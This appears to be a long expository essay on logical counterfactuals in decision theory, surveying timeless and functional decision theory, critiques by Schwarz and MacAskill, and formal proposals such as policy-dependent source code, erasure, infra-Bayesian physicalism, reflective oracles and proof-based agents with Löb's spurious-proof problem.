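Yudkowsky preferred to treat mathematical knowledge differently depending on whether it came from reasoning or from physical observation. The agent knows only from looking in a box that exactly one of D and E is true, so it should draw the box as a physical node with arrows from D and E. Surgery on the agent's output then changes D and the contents of the box, but not the digit.

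Drescher replied that physical observation and mathematical reasoning can't be kept apart as sources of knowledge. If he reads on an automatic theorem prover's printout that a conjecture is true, he has made a physical observation, but the printout is also the result of mathematical reasoning. He thought a timeless agent would make even worse errors if it couldn't use what it learned this way to find dependencies. But suppose the predictor has simulated the universe in enough detail to establish that its laws and initial conditions lead to a million dollars in this box. That is also a mathematical fact. If she includes it in her briefing, the agent can learn about the million through mathematics, with its eyes closed, and again infer the digit from its own choice.

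A simple ban on reasoning from one computation to another through a physical fact would also discard useful information. One participant described a game with three boxes, numbered 0 to 2. A hidden computation returns a number E, also from 0 to 2, and an agent that chooses box C wins 10^((E + C) mod 3) dollars. A perfect predictor predicts the choice as D and makes a screen show (E − D) mod 3. An agent that may not infer anything about E from the screen can only guess, and may win $1, $10 or $100. But an agent that always picks the box numbered one higher than the number on the screen, or box 0 if the screen shows 2, wins $100 whatever E is.

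Yudkowsky's own rule was narrower. The agent keeps its mathematical uncertainty in one place, where inferences run in both directions, and builds a directed graph of physical events on top of it. To evaluate an output, the agent supposes that output, draws the mathematical inferences that follow, and applies the results to the physical graph. If it has observed something that physically depends on a decision it hasn't finished making, it can use that observation only within the physical graph, not to draw mathematical inferences.

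This gives the right answer about π. Yudkowsky admitted that it looked ad hoc and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher thought it was circular, because the agent must already know which observations depend on its decision to apply a rule that is supposed to tell it what depends on its decision. Yudkowsky also noticed that D is as fixed as the digit. All of these outputs are mathematical constants, and changing any of them makes the model inconsistent. The intuition that the agent controls D and not E therefore needs support from outside logic.

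### The opponent who is a sheet of paper

Yudkowsky found that his rule also solved a problem in which Omega tells an agent that its decision in the prisoner's dilemma is the same as Agent X's. Agent X turns out to be a sheet of paper with "Defect" written on it. Omega simulated the agent, saw that it defected, and noticed that this matched the paper. The paper would still read "Defect" if the agent cooperated.

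An agent might instead study X's source code and prove that X returns the same output as the agent does, before anyone knows what that output is. Yudkowsky thought an agent controls X only if the correlation arises without anyone first computing the agent's decision. Otherwise the agent would be "correlated" with the price of fish and the weather, since anyone who knew the agent's output could announce that it matched some fact.

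Other participants didn't accept this. One argued that Omega's statement leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes, so the agent should cooperate regardless of why the choices match. Someone else pointed out that if X is known to be the "Defect" sheet, cooperating would only make Omega's statement false.

Suppose Omega makes the announcement whenever it would be true, the agent defects if it hears nothing, and the payoffs are those in the earlier table. Suppose first that half the opponents are sheets reading "Cooperate" and half are sheets reading "Defect". An agent that defects on hearing the announcement hears it only with the "Defect" sheets. It gets 1 from those and 3 from the others, an average of 2. An agent that cooperates on hearing the announcement hears it only with the "Cooperate" sheets. It gets 2 from those and 1 from the others, an average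 of 1.5. If the opponents are all copies of the agent, the announcement is always true, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. If the opponents are a mix of copies and equal numbers of the two kinds of sheet, cooperating is better when more than a third of them are copies.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that the reason for the match matters. But an agent can account for the reason without a special boundary in its graph, as long as it has beliefs about what kinds of opponent exist and evaluates its policy before hearing the announcement. It also has to know that a sheet of paper doesn't vary with its output, which is easy. It is much harder to know how much the output of a program that merely resembles the agent's own would vary with the agent's output.

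### Functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn the graph into a precise procedure in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). In their graph of the prisoner's dilemma between copies of an agent, one node represents the shared algorithm, with an arrow to each player's action, and the agent performs surgery on that node.

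They described two obstacles. An agent needs a way to find its algorithm inside a physical world, even if its opponent's program is written in another language or deliberately obscured. It also needs to account for algorithms that are correlated with its own but not identical. Suppose an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs an extra node for the source of randomness. With that node, the agent expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. But nobody had a general method for producing such a graph from a description of the world.

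The other obstacle is determining how a change to one algorithm's node should affect the other nodes. This is easy when an opponent explicitly copies the agent. Soares and Fallenstein couldn't say what should happen to an algorithm that is correlated with the agent but never refers to it, or to an opponent that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. They also saw, much as Drescher and Dai had in 2010, that an agent that could solve this problem could apply the solution directly to the whole environment and wouldn't need the graph. They replaced the graph with a search for proofs, and weren't sure that there is any satisfactory general method for reasoning about what would happen if an algorithm gave an output it can't give.

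Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output while other constraints, including logical and causal ones, still held as far as possible. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the link between agent and predictor *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that implement the same mathematical function must give the same output for logical rather than causal reasons, and the agent assumes that they would still match if the output were different.

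This definition is narrower than the one Drescher attacked. The simulator that predicts the agent implements the agent's decision function, but the module that checks a digit of π doesn't, so when the agent supposes a different output, it has no reason to suppose a different digit. However, the definition covers only systems that implement the same function, not programs that are merely similar, and it requires a fact about which function each system implements. Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to suppose a different output.

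### What Schwarz found missing

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz (2018) published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers some of the theory's recommendations insane, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises, but his criticisms of how the theory works don't depend on these cases.

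He says there are no good models for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and then reject the supposition. An agent that reasoned this way from a false supposition about a computation's output could conclude anything about the opaque box.

Yudkowsky had given Drescher a partial answer, much like the later one about the twin prime conjecture. He pointed out that mathematicians knew the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. This answer helps an agent that doesn't yet know its output, but it doesn't specify which inferences the agent should stop making once it can derive a contradiction.

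Schwarz also argues that the agent's beliefs under such a supposition wouldn't be probabilities in the classical sense. The agent is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that its function doesn't have the supposed output, so the agent would be certain of some statements but not of what they entail. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem from causal decision theory, because that theorem requires coherent probabilities. It is less serious for the project as a whole, since any agent that is uncertain about mathematics already violates the classical laws of probability.

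Schwarz's remaining worry is about what else changes when an agent supposes that functional decision theory recommends a different act. If the theory recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′, should an agent that supposes a different recommendation in P hold the one in P′ fixed? If it doesn't, it might choose an act in P because of the advantages of a different act in P′. If the supposition covers everyone who uses the theory, it also covers choices made in the past. Schwarz imagines a man who follows the theory and is sure that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed the theory in the same situation, so if it recommended not having children, he might never have existed. He prefers a miserable life to none, so he has children. Someone in his place who followed causal decision theory would have no children and be better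 off.

A reader replied that if each father's decision is certain to match his son's, the reasoning applies to every generation, and the story becomes inconsistent. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match to be only probable, and that he couldn't see any sense, even a statistical one, in which agents following functional decision theory would then do better in this case.

### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

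In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how an agent could tell what depends on its output. He points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she could base her prediction only on where people come from. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, that prediction is merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent takes both boxes. MacAskill concludes that the theory recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

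Abram Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks that would give up much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. Defenders can reasonably disagree, because they also want the agent to smoke in the lesion case and so already have to distinguish correlations that count from those that don't. Predicting from nationality looks more like the lesion case than like simulating the agent.

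MacAskill doubts that there can be a sharp line between prediction and mere correlation. If a physical trait causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box, an agent following functional decision theory ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. If instead someone looks at the trait, predicts the choice and puts the money in, the agent presumably takes one box. In the cases between these two, the person placing the money understands less and less of what he is doing, and at some point a tiny change in him must reverse the theory's recommendation.

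A sudden change in the recommendation isn't a problem in itself, because expected utilities can change gradually and still cross, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma when p − q reached 1/2. If dependence came in degrees, an intermediary who resembled the agent a little less would count a little less. But that requires a measure of how strongly one system's output depends on another's, and a definition of dependence based on implementing the same function doesn't provide one.

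MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which is the case. On most accounts of physical computation, one process runs many algorithms at once, depending on how someone maps its states. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined making a different choice.

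Under Yudkowsky's original definition of dependence, the minus sign makes no difference, because someone who knows how both calculators work can infer either display from the other, whatever the symbols mean. But under the same definition, the agent controls a digit of π. Requiring the two systems to implement the same function blocks the inference about π, but raises the question of whether the two calculators meet that requirement. A defender would need a definition that allows inference from one calculator to the other but not from the agent's choice to π. Yudkowsky's rule about observations was an attempt at such a definition, but it is circular, as Drescher pointed out.

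In a reply to MacAskill, Demski wrote that functional decision theory was left vague partly on purpose, because it was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He thought the indeterminacy was a problem for other decision theories too. For example, an evidential agent that is a computer program may be able to prove too much about its own actions. He said that updateless decision theory has a clear standard of success in single-player games, where the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior. He acknowledged that this doesn't deal with logical uncertainty or multiplayer games.

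Much of the public argument has been about whether an agent should choose by its prior after seeing what is in front of it, rather than about how computations depend on each other. In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent can take a box that it sees contains a bomb, or pay $100 to take an empty one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times left the bomb because she predicted that the agent would pay. Functional decision theory says the agent should take the bomb. Demski's defense is that, judged by the prior, an agent with this policy almost never meets a bomb and saves $100, so it does better in expectation if it values its life at less than $10²⁶. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate over such cases as an impasse, with both sides holding to their intuitions. In the bomb case, there is little doubt about how the prediction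 depends on the agent's computation, because the predictor simulated the agent.

When there is no exact simulation, dependence between computations remains uncertain. In a critique titled *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) asks whether changing one person's algorithm would also change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy, and how anyone could tell. A theory of logical uncertainty can say how likely the brother is to cooperate given that the first person does. But Yudkowsky's view also requires a fact about what the brother would have done, and nobody has yet supplied a rule for finding it.

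Schwarz doesn't see why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A in this situation. Such agents are possible, so the supposition contradicts nothing in mathematics.

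## Proposals that change what the agent reasons about

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2020) develops an idea close to Schwarz's. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, chooses action X over action Y, and later runs A and confirms that it returns X. To keep believing that it could have chosen Y, the robot seems to have to imagine a world in which A returns Y. Taylor thinks nobody will ever give a full account of such impossible worlds, and she proposes two ways to do without them.

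### Different source code, or no facts about untaken actions

One option, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. Before it chose, the robot was just uncertain about what it would do. It could then look for true statements of the form "if I take this action, I get at least this much" and choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. These statements are material conditionals, which are false only if the action happens and the consequence doesn't.

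In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, an agent can know that both players run the same program without yet knowing what the program returns. It can then establish "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", so it cooperates. Once it knows that it cooperated, it can also establish "if I defect, I get 1,000", because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

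Taylor sees this as a drawback. An observer who has already run the program can't use such conditionals to judge whether the agent chose well, because every conditional about the untaken action is true for that observer. The agent has the same problem if it becomes certain of its action too early. It can then "know" that any other action leads to disaster, and take the expected action for that reason. Nonrealism therefore keeps the agent from reasoning from an output it knows to be false only as long as it doesn't know what it will output.

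Taylor came to prefer her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. Source code is one way of implementing a policy, so two different policies can't have the same source code. If the robot's policy were to choose Y on seeing that its code is A, its code would have to be something other than A, perhaps B, and it would have seen B instead. A world in which the robot runs B contains no contradiction. But this supposition also changes the past, because the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to write it.

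For the two copies, the result then depends on why their programs match. Suppose the agent runs A, which cooperates, and it evaluates defecting by supposing that it runs B. If a company installed one program on both machines, the other player would be running B too, so the agent would get 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. But if two programmers wrote identical code independently, supposing that the agent's programmer wrote B is little evidence about what the other programmer wrote. The other player might still run A and cooperate, and the agent would then get 3 by defecting. Functional decision theory treats these cases alike because the players implement the same function in both.

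The agent also needs to know which program B is. One reader suggested using a copy of A that differs only in returning Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal, though she noted that an agent could be penalized in some problems for having special cases in its code. She conceded that B is underdetermined, but said this doesn't matter in most decision problems.

Demski thought it could matter a great deal. An agent might have learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it would have to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible worlds containing such a program might be very unlike the real one. If going right usually yields 100 in those worlds, the agent will go right.

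Demski gave the example of a series of programs with built-in exceptions. Program N goes right if at least N rounds have passed and it has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose 10% of the worlds that produce such programs have far higher rewards than the real world. By about N = 10, one of these programs is probably in a high-reward world. The agent then chooses to go right whenever it has gone left more than 90% of the time, so it never fully learns an easy lesson. Demski acknowledged that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason.

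Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger. If an agent known to be a perfect optimiser went right, we would naturally conclude that it isn't a perfect optimiser, not that perfect optimisation leads to the worse choice. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep the program fixed. But she also agreed that the problem resembles the smoking lesion, since in both cases the agent treats its action as evidence about what kind of agent it is. Her proposal replaces an impossible supposition with a possible one, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing among possible programs and the worlds that contain them.

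### Erasing knowledge until there is a choice

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) also wants to compare only consistent situations. Functional decision theory supposes that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a. Leong would instead replace f with a different function f′ that returns b on x, everywhere f appears, including in the predictor's model of the agent. He leaves open how f′ must resemble f. If what the agent knows is consistent with only one choice, he would erase some of that knowledge until more than one is possible.

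In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees $1,000,000 in the large box must be about to take only that box, so only one choice is consistent with what it sees. Leong erases what the agent knows about its decision, along with the fact that the large box is full. This leaves two situations. In one, the agent sees the large box full, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, it sees the large box empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Leong compares the two and recommends taking one box.

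The predictor still has to work out what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, even though no two-boxer can ever see it. Leong answers that the predictor gives the two-boxer's program an *input* representing a full box. A program can return an output for that input even if the situation it represents could never arise.

Erasure also handles a choice between $5 and $10. An agent that knows it maximises utility knows that it will take the $10, which leaves it nothing to compare. Leong has the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is then consistent with what the agent knows, so it can compare them and find that p = 0 is best.

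Forgetting this much can cause trouble when the agent has later choices to make. Leong adds a second stage to the transparent-box problem, in which a one-boxer can choose between $1,000 and $2,000 and a two-boxer between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it can't tell what one-boxing is worth, because some one-boxers go on to take the $1,000. Leong solves this by having the agent evaluate a single policy that covers all three decisions. The best policy that starts by one-boxing then earns $1,002,000, and the best that starts by two-boxing earns $10,001,000.

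An agent that followed this method would need to know what to erase. In an earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, Leong (2018) showed how much depends on the agent's information. Two players get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells Player 2 either that both players will make the same choice or that Player 1 will choose A. Player 2 chooses A in either case, so both statements are true, and the two cases differ physically only in what Player 2 hears. After the first statement, Player 2 treats Player 1's choice as varying with its own, but after the second, it treats that choice as fixed. Leong concluded that whether one choice depends on another has more to do with what an agent knows than with the physical state of the world.

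Player 2 makes the same choice either way in that game, but in the dilemma between copies, what the agent erases can change its choice. Suppose the agent has worked out that it defects, that the other player defects and that their outputs match. Any two of these facts imply the third, so to consider cooperating, the agent has to erase its own output and at least one other fact.

| What the agent forgets | Consistent situations that remain | Better choice |
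|---|---|---|
| **Its own output and the other player's** | Both cooperate (2) or both defect (1) | Cooperate |
| **Its own output and the match** | It cooperates alone (0) or both defect (1) | Defect |

Holding the match fixed gives functional decision theory's answer, while holding the other player's output fixed gives causal decision theory's. Both comparisons are consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which one is right.

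A commenter similarly complained that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the problem. Another objection in the comments was that people might be able to pick out the right facts only by analysing each problem by hand, from an outside perspective that the agent lacks. Leong answered that even hand analysis would be progress if it accounted for most intuitions about these cases, since it would reveal the assumptions behind them. This is a reasonable aim for a theorist evaluating agents, but it doesn't give the agent a procedure.

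In *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, also from 2019, Leong moved away from erasure. He preferred to weaken the assumption "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". He said that relaxing the assumption seems natural because of social convention, not mathematics. In a later discussion under *$1000 USD prize*, he called Taylor's policy-dependent source code potentially promising, but said that anyone trying to justify it will discover that counterfactuals are circular.

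### One hypothesis for programs and physics

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) builds the agent's uncertainty about programs into its hypotheses about the world. The agent has a finite list of programs that includes its own. A "computational universe" y assigns an output to each program on the list. With two programs that each return "cooperate" or "defect", there are four computational universes. Only one is mathematically correct, but the agent doesn't know which. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about y and the physical state x.

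The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a policy by its highest expected loss across the set. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, where the agent doesn't assign a definite probability.

Kosoy and Appel then define when the physical world runs a program. Their *bridge transform* adds to each pair (y, x) a set α of computational universes, always including y, that are consistent with all the information the physical world contains about the programs. The world runs a program exactly when every universe in α gives that program the same output, because physics then determines the output.

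Formally, the transform contains every distribution over triples (y, α, x) that passes a test for every function s from computational universes to computational universes. The test replaces each y with s(y), deletes the cases in which s(y) isn't in α, and ignores α in the rest. What remains must belong to the original hypothesis, which may include measures that add up to less than 1. Passing for every s means that the facts physics leaves open can change freely without contradicting the hypothesis.

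For example, suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program returns 1, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 0. The agent has no view about which output is correct. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total, so the transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the world isn't running the program. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the program returned, this upper limit would be 1.

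To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the triples in which its own program, according to y, follows that policy on every "real" history. A history is real if the physical world runs all the agent's decisions along the way and the computer is working correctly. Because of this limit, the agent isn't responsible for copies that someone runs with fake memories. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. The agent then finds the worst expected loss among the distributions confined to the remaining triples.

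In the dilemma between copies, suppose a hypothesis allows only the computational universes in which both programs return the same output. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, only the universe in which both cooperate remains. Cooperating then gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1, so the agent cooperates, with a higher payoff treated as a lower loss. If the hypothesis instead allows all four universes and does not constrain their probabilities, the worst payoff is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent defects. A supposed policy therefore affects beliefs about another program through the hypothesis's joint constraints on their outputs, without requiring a causal graph of computations.

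It also avoids dividing by zero. For each policy, the set of distributions can include some in which the agent certainly follows that policy, and supposing the policy means selecting these. If the agent instead used an ordinary probability distribution that ruled out a policy, nothing would remain after the selection. The formalism would assign zero loss to this empty result, so the agent would favour exactly the policies it had ruled out. Kosoy says that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour for counterfactuals to be meaningful.

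The agent's actual program may not produce a supposed output, but the hypothesis still allows it. The difficult question is now which combinations of outputs a hypothesis should allow when two programs are similar but not identical. Kosoy and Appel suggest a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and Kosoy describes finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence as a big open problem.

The formalism also restricts what an agent can want. The transform can establish that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at physics might reveal further computations. If an agent prefers that some computation not run, no policy can reduce that part of its loss, because it judges policies by the worst case and so always assumes that the computation may be running. In effect, running more computations can never make things worse for the agent, which Kosoy and Appel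 call the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome for this agent, and having both must be the best. More generally, a selfish agent has to regard death as the worst outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad overall.

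People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so the principle doesn't fit human preferences. When asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy answered "I don't know" and listed some possibilities. She and Appel had suggested that humans might not be perfect physicalists, or that something might be wrong with the formalism. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that he says don't require the principle.

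### Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

If two agents each predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. No program can predict every program either, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an idealised device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle returns yes half the time and no half the time, the machine is equally likely to output 1 or 0, so neither answer is wrong.

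Agents with a reflective oracle can reason about what other agents will do, treating them as ordinary parts of the environment. But the agents in *Reflective Oracles* use causal decision theory, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory, which also recommends defecting. Consistent predictions therefore don't settle what an agent should conclude about its copy when it supposes that it acts differently.

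A recent successor, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), constructs a class of policies for which players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer could approximate their answers ever more closely, though there may be no way to tell when the approximation is close enough. Real agents could therefore conceivably approximate such an oracle. But the result requires all players to use the same oracle, which the paper's conclusion calls a critical assumption that is hard to justify.

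*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes a bigger change by giving the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes its own policy as well as everyone else's. A conventional Bayesian agent has beliefs about environments and treats its own policy as separate from them. The proposed agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so an action can be evidence about what kind of universe it lives in, and therefore about what other agents will do.

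A small example shows the effect. Suppose an agent gives probability w to universes in which it and another player share a program, half of which cooperate and half of which defect. In the remaining universes, the two choices are independent and each is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. The probabilities p and q that the other cooperates, given that the agent cooperates or defects, are then

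p = (1 + w)/2

q = (1 − w)/2

and p − q is simply w. If w is 0.8, the agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that kept its own policy out of its hypotheses would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it did itself, and would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that something like w arises from a preference for simple explanations. They use a Solomonoff prior, which gives a universe more probability the shorter its description is. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the descriptions of similar agents can share code. They show that under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. This supports Dai's view, since the correlation comes from a general prior.

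The agent may still defect, though. Sharing some information requires only a nonzero correlation, but cooperating in this dilemma requires p − q to be above 1/2. With w at 0.1, the agent expects 1.1 from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the correlation is large enough in any particular game.

Meulemans and colleagues also show that if each agent gives positive probability to the universe it is actually in, a condition known as having a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the truth along the history that actually occurs. The agents converge to approximately playing what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, the researchers construct the Reflective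 Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

A subjective equilibrium can depend on beliefs that the agents never test. Suppose two exact copies defect every round, and each cares only about the current round. Each sees the other defect whenever it defects, so q approaches 0. But neither ever cooperates, so neither learns whether its p, the probability that the other would cooperate if it did, is accurate. If p is 0.4, each agent expects 0.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it keeps defecting. This is a subjective equilibrium, even though each copy would get 2 if both cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium that uses the true similarities between agents, but they prove convergence to it only under additional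 conditions.

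## Deducing the consequences of an assumed output by proof

Mathematicians work out the consequences of an assumption by proving things from it, and an agent could do the same with assumptions about its own output. It would assume that its program returns *a*, look for a proof of how much money it then gets, and repeat this for every *a* it might return. This method needs no causal graph and no rule about what to forget. However, only one of these assumptions is true, and a false one can be used to prove that the agent gets any amount at all.

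### What follows from a falsehood

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this explosion, and it takes only a few steps. Suppose an agent knows that its program returns 1 and then assumes that it returns 2:

1. The program returns 1, as the agent knows.
2. So either the program returns 1 or the agent gets a billion dollars, since the first half is true.
3. By assumption the program returns 2, so it doesn't return 1.
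4. So the agent gets a billion dollars.

The same steps would show that it loses a billion dollars.

*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* records a contrast that Yudkowsky added to his example of the Taniyama conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. "The Taniyama conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem" and "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" are both logically valid, but people treat them quite differently because of how they are proved. The proof of the first starts from an imagined counterexample to Fermat's theorem and builds a curve that can't exist if the conjecture is true. The proof of the second uses nothing about Fermat's theorem and would prove its negation just as well. In his definition of dependence, Yudkowsky therefore had the agent suppose only outputs "not yet known to be impossible".

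Ignorance may not be the whole difference, though. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it is false. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if it were true, and that would still seem the right consequence to imagine even after someone proved it false.

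Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles and disagree about how to treat them. Some accept Stalnaker's result that all of them are true, which gives an agent no way to compare its actions. Others add impossible worlds, where 17 can be even without everything else being true, and consider what holds in the impossible worlds most like ours. To use this approach, an agent has to know whether a world where it cooperates and its copy defects is more like ours than one where both cooperate, which is what it was trying to find out.

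### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, found a way for an agent to reason from false assumptions without explosion. In his setup, the world is a program that takes no input, calls the agent, and returns a utility. The agent has its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". It then returns the A paired with the largest U it found.

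In Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the opaque box unless the agent returns 2, meaning "both boxes", and then pays out according to what the agent returns. Anyone who reads this program can prove, without looking at how the agent works, that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000. The agent finds both proofs and returns 1. In the comments, Slepnev added that the prediction could come from a second program instead. If the agent can prove that the second program always returns the same output as the agent, it reaches the same decision.

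One of the two statements starts from a false assumption, but if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't derive a contradiction from it. Suppose it could derive one from "the agent returns 2". Anything follows from a contradiction, so it could also prove that returning 2 leads to a billion dollars. Because a billion is more than a million, it would return 2. The assumption would then be true, and since the agent had derived a contradiction from it, arithmetic would be inconsistent.

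The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of axioms for arithmetic can be used to prove its own consistency. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't return 2, it could use explosion after all. Its own proofs leave both outputs open, which is the condition Yudkowsky wanted.

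Slepnev claimed this only for the agent's reasoning about itself. He wrote that the agent would "fail miserably" if it tried to work out another agent's options in the same way. The proofs also don't establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A commenter pointed out that the method guarantees the statement about the action the agent takes, but the statement about the other action has no clear meaning outside the algorithm.

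The commenter then replaced the proofs with a function that gives probabilities to logical statements. Suppose the world pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. A malicious function gives 99% to "if the agent returns 1, the world pays 1" and 99% to "if the agent returns 2, the world pays 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent didn't return 1 and the second because it returned 2 and got 5. So a module that gives high probability only to true statements can still make the agent choose the worst action, and counting its errors wouldn't reveal the problem. This counts against any version of Dai's view that only requires the module to be accurate about "if" statements of this kind.

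### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

Restricting the agent to valid proofs doesn't remove the danger. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It receives whatever amount it returns. The agent searches for a proof that "if I return 5, I get x, and if I return 10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

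The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that in some system of axioms one can prove the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, P itself is then provable in the system. This is surprising, because one might hope to prove that statement about every P, as a general assurance that the system is reliable. Löb showed that one can prove it only for those P that are provable anyway. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

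□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, it gets $5, and if the agent returns 10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is also true, as is any other statement that begins "if the agent returns 10".
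5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 used only the source code of the agent and the world, so this conclusion is itself provable.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it leads to $0, and this is true only because the agent turns it down. Drescher's worry about action A6 was an informal version of a similar problem. Searching longer doesn't help, because a long enough search is how the agent finds the spurious proof. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either. If the agent is 95% sure that this is the situation it faces, the same argument can still hold within that 95%.

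Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10, because it doesn't stop at the first comparison it can prove, and the proof that returning 10 pays $10 is very short. But the agent depends on a maximum proof length that somebody had to choose, and if the proof of an action's true payoff is longer than that, a good decision isn't guaranteed.

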